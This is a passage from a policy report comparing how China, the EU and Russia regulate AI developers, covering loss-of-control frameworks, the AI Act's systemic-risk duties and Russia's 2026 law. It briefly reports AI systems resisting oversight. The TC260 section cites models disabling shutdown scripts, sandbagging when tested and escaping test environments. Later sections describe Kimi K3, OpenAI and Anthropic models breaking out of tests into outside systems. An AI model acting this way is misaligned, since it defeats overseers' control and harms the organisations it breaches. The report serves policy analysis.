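The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house without filing anything under these rules. The rules set no training compute threshold, so the CAC may not learn of a very large training run until the company wants to launch a product.

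Ethics rules issued in March 2026 apply to some of this earlier work. Organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review those activities. As Latham & Watkins explain, outside experts must also examine certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. Those categories fit a companion app or a medical system better than a model that writes attack code. For other projects, the main check is the organisation's own ethics committee.

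Open-weight models matter more in China than in the United States because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. The generative AI rules have no separate procedure for publishing weights. A business that uses downloaded weights to run a public chatbot in China must get the service approved, but people who run the model privately or abroad need no approval. Someone elsewhere can therefore remove the safeguards from a model even if a chatbot built on it has passed every content test in Shanghai.

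The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards body TC260, lists removable safeguards among the weaknesses of open-source models. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit safeguards designed by a single company.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 has published three versions of this framework under the CAC's guidance. In the first, published in September 2024, the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate, seek power and compete with humans for control. The second, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that the second version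 also covered catastrophic risks in more depth and focused much more on open-source models.

In Version 3.0, of September 2026, TC260 treats part of the danger as already present. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its pace and direction might exceed what people can predict and control. TC260 calls for internationally shared rules on catastrophic risks, but it also names promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

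The framework is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Chinese companies need regulators' approval to do business, so a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice. For example, the chatbot standard was formally only a technical document in 2024, but companies had to base their security assessments on it. There is little sign so far that regulators use the framework's sections on loss of control in the same way.

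China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to setting specific duties. According to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. But guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own, and these mostly set goals rather than tests that an agent could fail.

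### Is China stricter than the United States?

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than the United States, where a company can release one without asking permission. A company in China has to pass content tests before release, and officials can suspend its service afterwards.

SB 53's reporting duties apply even when a large Californian developer keeps its models in-house, while China's generative AI rules do not cover internal models. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This requirement would probably cover a damaging attack by an AI agent, but it is poorly suited to a model that deceives its testers without harming a network.

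The maximum fines are similar, at about $1.4 million under China's Cybersecurity Law and $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But Chinese regulators can also order a company to suspend its product, which threatens a large developer far more than either fine. China therefore controls market access more strictly and has stronger enforcement powers, while California imposes more specific duties on catastrophic risk.

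### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Critics often say that China's rules protect the Communist Party's control of information and leave dangerous capabilities to voluntary standards, and the chatbot standard supports much of this criticism. The first of its five groups of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subversion or separatism, and the test bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in that group. The 2024 document also included instructions for providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or replicate or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it did not set a number of test questions or a pass mark for these dangers.

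Tests of written answers would also miss much of what makes an agent dangerous. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an ability that a bank of 2,000 questions about prohibited content would not reveal.

The binding rules protect the public as well as the Party. The same tests cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, and their category of prohibited content includes terrorism and violence. Labels on deepfakes help people avoid fraud, and the rules on human-like services protect children. Officials have also built a system for testing models before release, and could add tests of hacking or biological knowledge to it much faster than a government starting from nothing.

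They have been slow to do so, perhaps because many experts did not consider the danger urgent. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

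Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose about AI's larger dangers. In discussing China's industry, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them.

Chinese developers' safety practices improved that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek hired an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of a new model. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. These steps show that Chinese companies can do such work and still compete, but the binding rules do not specifically require them, so companies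 could easily reverse them.

Thorbecke argues that the Party has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten its power, because it is concerned with control. That is plausible, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But a government that wants control can still underestimate how hard it will be to keep, especially if it also wants its companies to catch up with American ones.

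### Prospects for a general AI law

China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred more generally to legislation for AI's healthy development. China therefore met the 2017 plan's goal of an initial legal system by 2025 mainly through regulations on particular services.

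The project has since revived. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Three days later, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but it has not yet passed a general AI law.

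Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's entire life cycle. If the future law makes such standards binding from the start of development, it could cover internal models that the current rules exempt. Wang did not announce a date or a draft, and the description would also fit a law that mainly promotes the industry.

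## What did the European Union regulate in the late 2010s, and what binds AI developers there now?

In the late 2010s, the European Union's data protection law restricted automated decisions about people, but no EU rule dealt with dangerous general-purpose systems. The AI Act of 2024 now requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, but only for models that reach the EU market. EU officials gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026 but had not opened a formal case by early December. Neither US federal law nor Chinese law contains a comparable duty.

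### Robots, data and ethics, 2017 to 2020

In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on robots and AI that would cover legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. The Commission could refuse, but according to the law firm Dentons, it had to justify a refusal.

Members of the Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots and asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and AI. They thought it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and they accepted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. But their description of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", which fits a delivery robot far better than an AI model running on a remote server.

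In the most contested passage, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. A company is a legal person that can own money and be sued. An electronic person might similarly have had a fund to pay victims when nobody could trace the harm to a particular manufacturer, owner or user.

In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 experts argued that electronic personhood overrated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape liability. The liability objection is hard to answer, because a robot has only the money that people set aside for it, and compulsory insurance (which the resolution also suggested) could pay victims without creating a new legal person. The resolution accepted that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The Commission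 never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI.

The Commission's April 2018 AI strategy dealt largely with money, skills and jobs, and placed no duties on developers. It aimed to raise total public and private investment to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and promised ethics guidelines.

In the late 2010s, the European Union regulated some automated decisions through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a bank may let a program reject loan applications without human involvement only if this is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on a contract or consent,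 it must also let the applicant contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR covers AI developers whenever they process personal data, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority used it to force ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. But the GDPR does not let regulators act against a model just because it can write attack code or help someone make a pathogen.

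In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission published the promised ethics guidelines. The guidelines set out seven voluntary requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness, and mentioned artificial general intelligence and superintelligence only in a footnote, which said that many people thought such concerns unrealistic. In February 2020 the Commission's White Paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. As a consultation document it created no duties itself, but it led to the AI Act.

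### The AI Act's risk tiers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses, but general-purpose models have no single use, so they fit this scheme poorly. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on such models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages.

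The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and some forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems if their providers manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. High-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Lighter transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The Act sets no specific duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

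### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Companies need technical standards to know how to meet the high-risk requirements. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. Member states also had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

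The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) therefore postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started.

| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans | None |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | None |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency rules | Four more months for older systems to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content |
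| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | Added |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | None |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Delayed by 16 months |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed by 12 months |

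The Omnibus weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures to support such learning. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right in finding that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. The delay matters less for the dangers of advanced AI than it may seem, since the dates for frontier model rules did not change. The main exception is the rules for AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, which now start in December 2027.

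The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. It made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises, demand access to these systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

### Models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are largely exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

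The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. It could use this power to cover small but capable models made by distillation, if officials notice them in time.

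Providers of these models have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack and theft.

The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the main powers. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

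### The Code of Practice

The Act states the four duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that follows this chapter writes a framework for managing risk and sends it to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these it defines risk levels, mostly by what a model can do, and decides in advance which it will accept. When it releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally also test the model. The Code sets deadlines for first reports of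 serious incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

As in California, the company chooses how much risk to accept, but in the EU the AI Office can challenge that choice and ultimately restrict the model.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. European Parliament Research points out that only formal harmonised standards, not the Code, create a legal presumption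 of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On August 24 the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their four duties, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

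Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from controlled tests. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). She could only urge them, because the Act does not require official approval before a release.

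Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission might open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision could slip into January (Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission says publicly that it is "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

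Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office will probably have to rely heavily on what companies tell it because its team is so small.

### What the Act does not reach

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A developer that sells a model to both armies and ordinary businesses must still comply for the civilian version. The Act also excludes models made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

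The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on whether the model is offered in Europe. If a Californian company uses its strongest model only for its own research and never offers it in Europe, the Act gives the company no duties for that model, though California's SB 53 may.

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers accidents during testing. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission interpreted a provider's duties as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. That interpretation would cover many pre-release tests, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the argument is weaker for a model that the provider never releases.

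A separate problem is that the definition of a serious incident covers only death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. An agent that enters a company's network during a test and damages nothing may meet none of these conditions, even if its behaviour is alarming. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

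A Chinese company that makes an open-weight model with systemic risk available in the EU has the same duties as OpenAI and must appoint a representative there. But the Commission may struggle to collect a fine if the company has no European assets, and nobody can recall copies of the model that have already been downloaded.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on rules elsewhere the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product costs more, and governments may copy EU laws. The GDPR spread in both ways. Brazil's data protection law, for example, borrows heavily from it.

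European rules could plausibly affect frontier models used outside Europe, because a developer usually trains a model once for the whole world. If it tests that model for biological risks in order to sell it in Europe, users elsewhere benefit from the same tests. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing the unpredictability of European regulators. Large American developers have mostly preferred to stay in the market and sign the Code.

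The evidence that governments are copying the AI Act is weaker. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also singles out high-impact uses and models with very high training compute. California's SB 53, signed two months after the Code came out, requires similar frameworks and incident reports. But several leading developers had published such frameworks before either document existed, so both may have drawn on industry practice. The Trump administration is trying to override such state laws.

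Washington and European industry have both pressed the EU to weaken its rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation. That same week the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI prove their claims in court. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, and they got part of it through the Omnibus.

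So far the EU has given way to the pressure mainly on high-risk uses and liability. It kept the systemic-risk duties, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office more power. Its retreat on liability was only partial. For products sold from December 9, 2026, a revised directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of fault.

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will strain the systemic-risk rules more than the Omnibus did. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies, so a large fine could start a trade dispute. If the Commission avoids fines to prevent one, other governments will have little reason to copy its rules.

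## What did Russia regulate in the late 2010s, and what binds AI developers there now?

Russia has not followed the EU in regulating the most capable models. In the late 2010s, its government promoted AI and set almost no limits on it. Its first law devoted to AI, which President Vladimir Putin signed on July 26, 2026, mainly supports Russian developers. Starting in March 2027, the law requires security measures only from developers whose models have one of two official statuses. No provision deals specifically with loss of control or the use of AI to make weapons.

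### Promotion without limits, 2016 to 2020

On September 1, 2017, at an open lesson for the start of the school year, Putin told students in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Commentators often quote the line as evidence of an arms race. In the same talk, Putin mentioned threats that were hard to predict, said it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its AI knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Russia did not yet have a national AI strategy.

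Dmitry Grishin, who chaired the internet company Mail.Ru Group and ran a robotics investment fund, commissioned the first detailed legal proposal, a set of amendments to Russia's Civil Code drafted by the law firm Dentons. The draft, published in December 2016 and known as the Grishin law, would have created "robot-agents" that could own property and pay their debts out of it. The European Parliament suggested "electronic persons" two months later, and the same objection about liability applies to both ideas. The Grishin law had no official status, and Russia's parliament never adopted it. In 2017 two Dentons lawyers also drafted a model international convention that would have required an emergency "red button" on robots working near people, but it remained a private proposal.

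In October 2019, Putin approved by decree a national AI strategy to 2030, which dealt mostly with research, data, computing hardware, training and favourable regulation. The strategy also described "universal (strong)" AI, which could think and adapt like a person, as a difficult scientific problem whose solution might have negative consequences. To address those consequences, it set out a general principle of preventing and minimising risks, which placed no specific duty on developers.

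In April 2020 parliament passed a law that set up a five-year experiment in Moscow, starting that July. Companies on a city register could test AI under relaxed rules and use anonymised personal data. A second law, passed in July 2020, allowed similar experiments elsewhere, and in one of them driverless lorries have run between Moscow and St Petersburg. In 2024 parliament required companies testing AI in these experiments to insure themselves against harming people or property.

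The government's August 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics advised officials to encourage the technology and restrict it only where the risk of harm was objectively high. It was a plan for future legislation and did not bind companies.

A voluntary code of ethics from October 2021 went further on advanced AI. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, helped write it. One provision deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. It calls for signatories to cooperate in preventing threats from strong AI and for the state to control how people use such systems.

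### From a broad draft to a 13-article act

Officials continued to prefer principles for several years. In August 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and the AI Alliance drafted a concept for regulation until 2030 that included a ban on causing harm but no specific bills, according to www1.ru (2025). In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI (Business Magazine, *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development*, 2026).

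On March 18, 2026, the ministry opened a consultation on a much more ambitious bill. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) and Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describe its main requirements. The table compares these requirements with those in the act that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed on July 8.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Act of July 2026 |
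|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models |
| Testing | Operators test systems for uses that could break Russian law | Checks only for models seeking an official status |
| "Trusted" models | Federal agencies verify their security; state systems and critical infrastructure may use no others | Dropped |
| Critical infrastructure | Operators log incidents and disconnect AI at once if it threatens harm | No such duty |
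| Labels on AI-generated content | Compulsory in advertising; services with over 100,000 daily Russian users add missing labels or delete the content | Optional |
| Liability | Divided among developers, operators, service owners and users | Left to existing law |

The duty to disconnect came closer than anything else in the draft to addressing loss of control. But a power company could disconnect the AI only if it noticed the problem in time and could run the grid without it.

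The best-documented objection came from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a group of private law experts. It found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, the draft would have protected original works made with AI even if no human had created them.

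Denuo says this criticism led to the removal of several provisions, including those on liability, AI-generated works and trusted models. Objections about private law explain the first two removals better than the loss of security checks. A change in the bill's purpose probably mattered too. In www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who heads the government's staff, says the task is to give domestic AI priority support and get key industries to use more of it.

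The broader rules may return. A July briefing by the law firm Firm.One, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), lists the March draft among further federal laws still in preparation.

### What the act requires

The new bill reached the Duma on June 25, and Putin signed it on July 26 as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the law appeared on the official legal portal the same day.

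The act applies to "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the act defines these as software that meets all five conditions: it performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above a human's, learns from data, serves as a basis for other software, handles many different tasks and contains at least 1 billion parameters.

A billion parameters is a low threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. The definition therefore covers every frontier model and many that can run on a phone, but excludes specialised programs such as a tool that only designs proteins.

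Most of the act concerns two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". The developer of either must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second nationality, control more than half the votes. The company must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

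A sovereign model has to be the developer's own work at every stage, and the developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components with an open-source licence. Russian firms often build on Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so many of them can realistically aim only for the national category.

Developers of models in either category can receive state support, and they may train on lawfully obtained or freely accessible copyrighted works. In return, they must take measures to keep the model secure, set rules for its use, updating and retirement, and keep documents that allow others to assess its safety. The act doesn't list the security measures.

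From March 1, 2027, the government can also decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) points out that the eventual list may be longer. The act does not otherwise ban foreign models.

Users can choose whether to label audio and visual material as AI-generated, but social platforms with more than 500,000 daily Russian users must give them a way to do so.

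The act's general provisions took effect on September 1, 2026. The rules on the two categories, developers' duties and labelling take effect on March 1, 2027. Information systems whose models already exist on that date are exempt until September 1, 2032 from any requirement to use Russian models, as long as their data stays in Russia.

### How a model would get official status

The procedure for obtaining a status was still a draft in early December 2026. The ministry had published it for consultation on November 27. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the steps.

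Suppose a Moscow company adapts a DeepSeek model and wants to sell it to a ministry that may use only Russian models. The company must first show that it controls the model's essential characteristics and can freely retrain it. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences then tests whether the model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". If the model passes, the company applies to the Ministry of Digital Development, which checks the documents and asks the security agencies for approval. A government commission makes the final decision, and the Ministry of Digital Development enters approved models in a public register.

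Like China's review of chatbots, this procedure deals with content, but a Russian company can skip it if it does not need state support or access to restricted markets.

The security agencies could ask about hacking or biological weapons as part of the process, but the published outline does not require them to. Their more obvious concerns are foreign control and leaks of state data.

### Misuse and loss of control

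The act's safety duties apply only to sovereign and national models, so a Russian company could train a very capable model for internal use, or publish its weights, without being subject to any of these duties. The act does not require developers to report large training runs, test for dangerous capabilities or notify the authorities when a model escapes its test environment. It also gives officials no general power to block a release.

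The underlying problem, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026), is that the act endorses a risk-based approach but does not define levels of risk, set rules for assessing them or specify who is responsible for damage. Later regulations could fill some of these gaps, especially by defining "security measures", but unless parliament changes the law, they would apply only to companies that seek a status.

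Older laws cover part of the danger. Russia's Criminal Code punishes people who create malicious software or develop weapons of mass destruction. Since 2018, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report computer incidents to the state. As in the United States, such laws are poorly suited to a developer whose model does something nobody intended.

Putin addressed that problem more directly at a conference in Moscow on November 26, 2026. He said AI models were becoming more cunning and even trying to get around prohibitions, and he called for defining what AI agents may not do without human control, according to Vesti's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026). He also proposed liability insurance for developers and the services that use their systems. Kommersant's *Путин: нужно разработать правовые нормы для ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that he wants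 digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on rules and submit them to the government.

Such limits could become Russia's first binding rules on AI that acts beyond its instructions. But Putin was talking largely about agents that sign contracts and make payments, the industry would write the first version of the limits, and on the same day he warned against excessive restrictions. In the same speech he called for an updated national AI strategy to 2036 to help Russia become a leader in the field (Luan, 2026, *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*).

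### How much Russia matters to a global agreement

Russia is a minor developer of frontier AI. The Gaidar Institute puts venture investment in Russian AI at $70.7 million in 2025, less than the cost of developing one leading system from scratch. Total spending is higher, because Sber and Yandex can pay for models out of their own revenue. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a model with 702 billion parameters, so Russian engineers can train large systems. But they have much less computing power than their American and Chinese competitors, and since 2022 Western export controls have forced Russian buyers to obtain advanced chips through intermediaries.

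An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most frontier AI development without Russia. Waiting for Russia to sign would give it a veto that its AI industry does not justify.

Maintaining such an agreement without Russia would be harder. Russian intelligence services have repeatedly broken into well-defended American networks, including Microsoft's in a breach disclosed in January 2024. If they stole the weights of a frontier model, Russia could run it with far less computing power than its developer needed to train it. More efficient training methods and better open-weight models would also make Russia's chip shortage matter less over time.

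Russia can also obstruct enforcement, because as a permanent member of the UN Security Council it can veto sanctions against a state that breaks a treaty. In March 2024 it used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. The parties to an AI agreement could reduce this problem by enforcing the agreement themselves. For example, they could refuse to sell chips to violators, since the United States and its allies control much of the chip supply chain.

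They could not easily force Russia to join, because it has the world's largest stock of nuclear warheads. But Russia also has a reason to negotiate, because it would lose the main basis of its status as a great power if American or Chinese superintelligence could find its submarines or disable its command systems. A country behind in a race also has more to gain from limits on the leaders.

Russia would probably insist on terms that let it catch up, and it might resist inspections of the Russian-owned data centres that its new law treats as a matter of national independence. It has also opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, so it might not accept limits on itself even though it has an interest in restraining stronger rivals.

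## Which dangers do the four systems together leave uncovered?

The largest gap shared by the United States, China, the European Union and Russia is in the period before a model reaches the market. Developers don't need permission to train a dangerous model in any of the four, and no authority has explicit power to stop them from training one or using it internally. The four also do little about military AI, open-weight models after their release, and accidents that reveal a danger without causing much damage.

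### The four systems compared

| | Late 2010s, all four | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 | European Union, December 2026 | Russia, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Tests before release | Only for some products, such as medical devices | Voluntary federal review; California requires a safety framework and a report at release | Content tests for public chatbots | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Only for models seeking an official status |
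| Models used only inside the developer | No AI-specific duties | California requires regular summaries of risk assessments | Ethics review of some projects | No duties if the model never reaches the EU market | No duties |
| Incident reporting | No AI-specific duties | California now, New York from January 2027 | Illegal output and serious cybersecurity incidents | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Computer incidents in critical infrastructure |
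| Open-weight release | No rules | Same duties as for other frontier models | No separate procedure | Full duties for models with systemic risk | No rules |
| Military use | US directive on autonomous weapons | Same directive, revised in 2023 | Outside the rules on public AI services | Outside the AI Act | No limits in the 2026 act |
| Power to halt a dangerous project | General powers, such as product recalls | No AI-specific federal power | Can suspend public services | Can restrict or withdraw models on the market | Can refuse an official status |

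Most of the change since the late 2010s concerns products that companies offer to the public. Incident reporting is especially new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had made it compulsory for general-purpose AI. California's reporting requirement took effect six months later.

Regulation of military use has changed least. Almost none of the duties in the table would apply to a government that built its own frontier model for its armed forces, because the rules mainly cover companies and their products. Such a model could be more dangerous than a commercial one, for example if it controlled weapons, and outsiders would know less about it.

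The last row understates what governments could do in an emergency. Chinese and Russian officials can put heavy pressure on a company without citing an AI rule, and a US president might try to use emergency economic powers. But officials can only stop a project they know about, and they get little information about models that companies have not yet released.

### One model in four jurisdictions

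Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which California's law can apply. It uses the model internally for six months to write code and run experiments, then publishes the weights worldwide. EU law would apply to the release if the company made the model available in Europe, whether the company was in San Francisco, Shanghai, Paris or Moscow.

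The companies in San Francisco, Shanghai and Moscow do not have to tell their own governments anything during training. President Biden's 2023 order would have required the American company to report the training run, but President Trump revoked the order. A company that already plans a European release must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10²⁵ operations. A company that has not decided whether to release in Europe could argue that it does not have this duty yet. The Commission could not forbid the training in either case.

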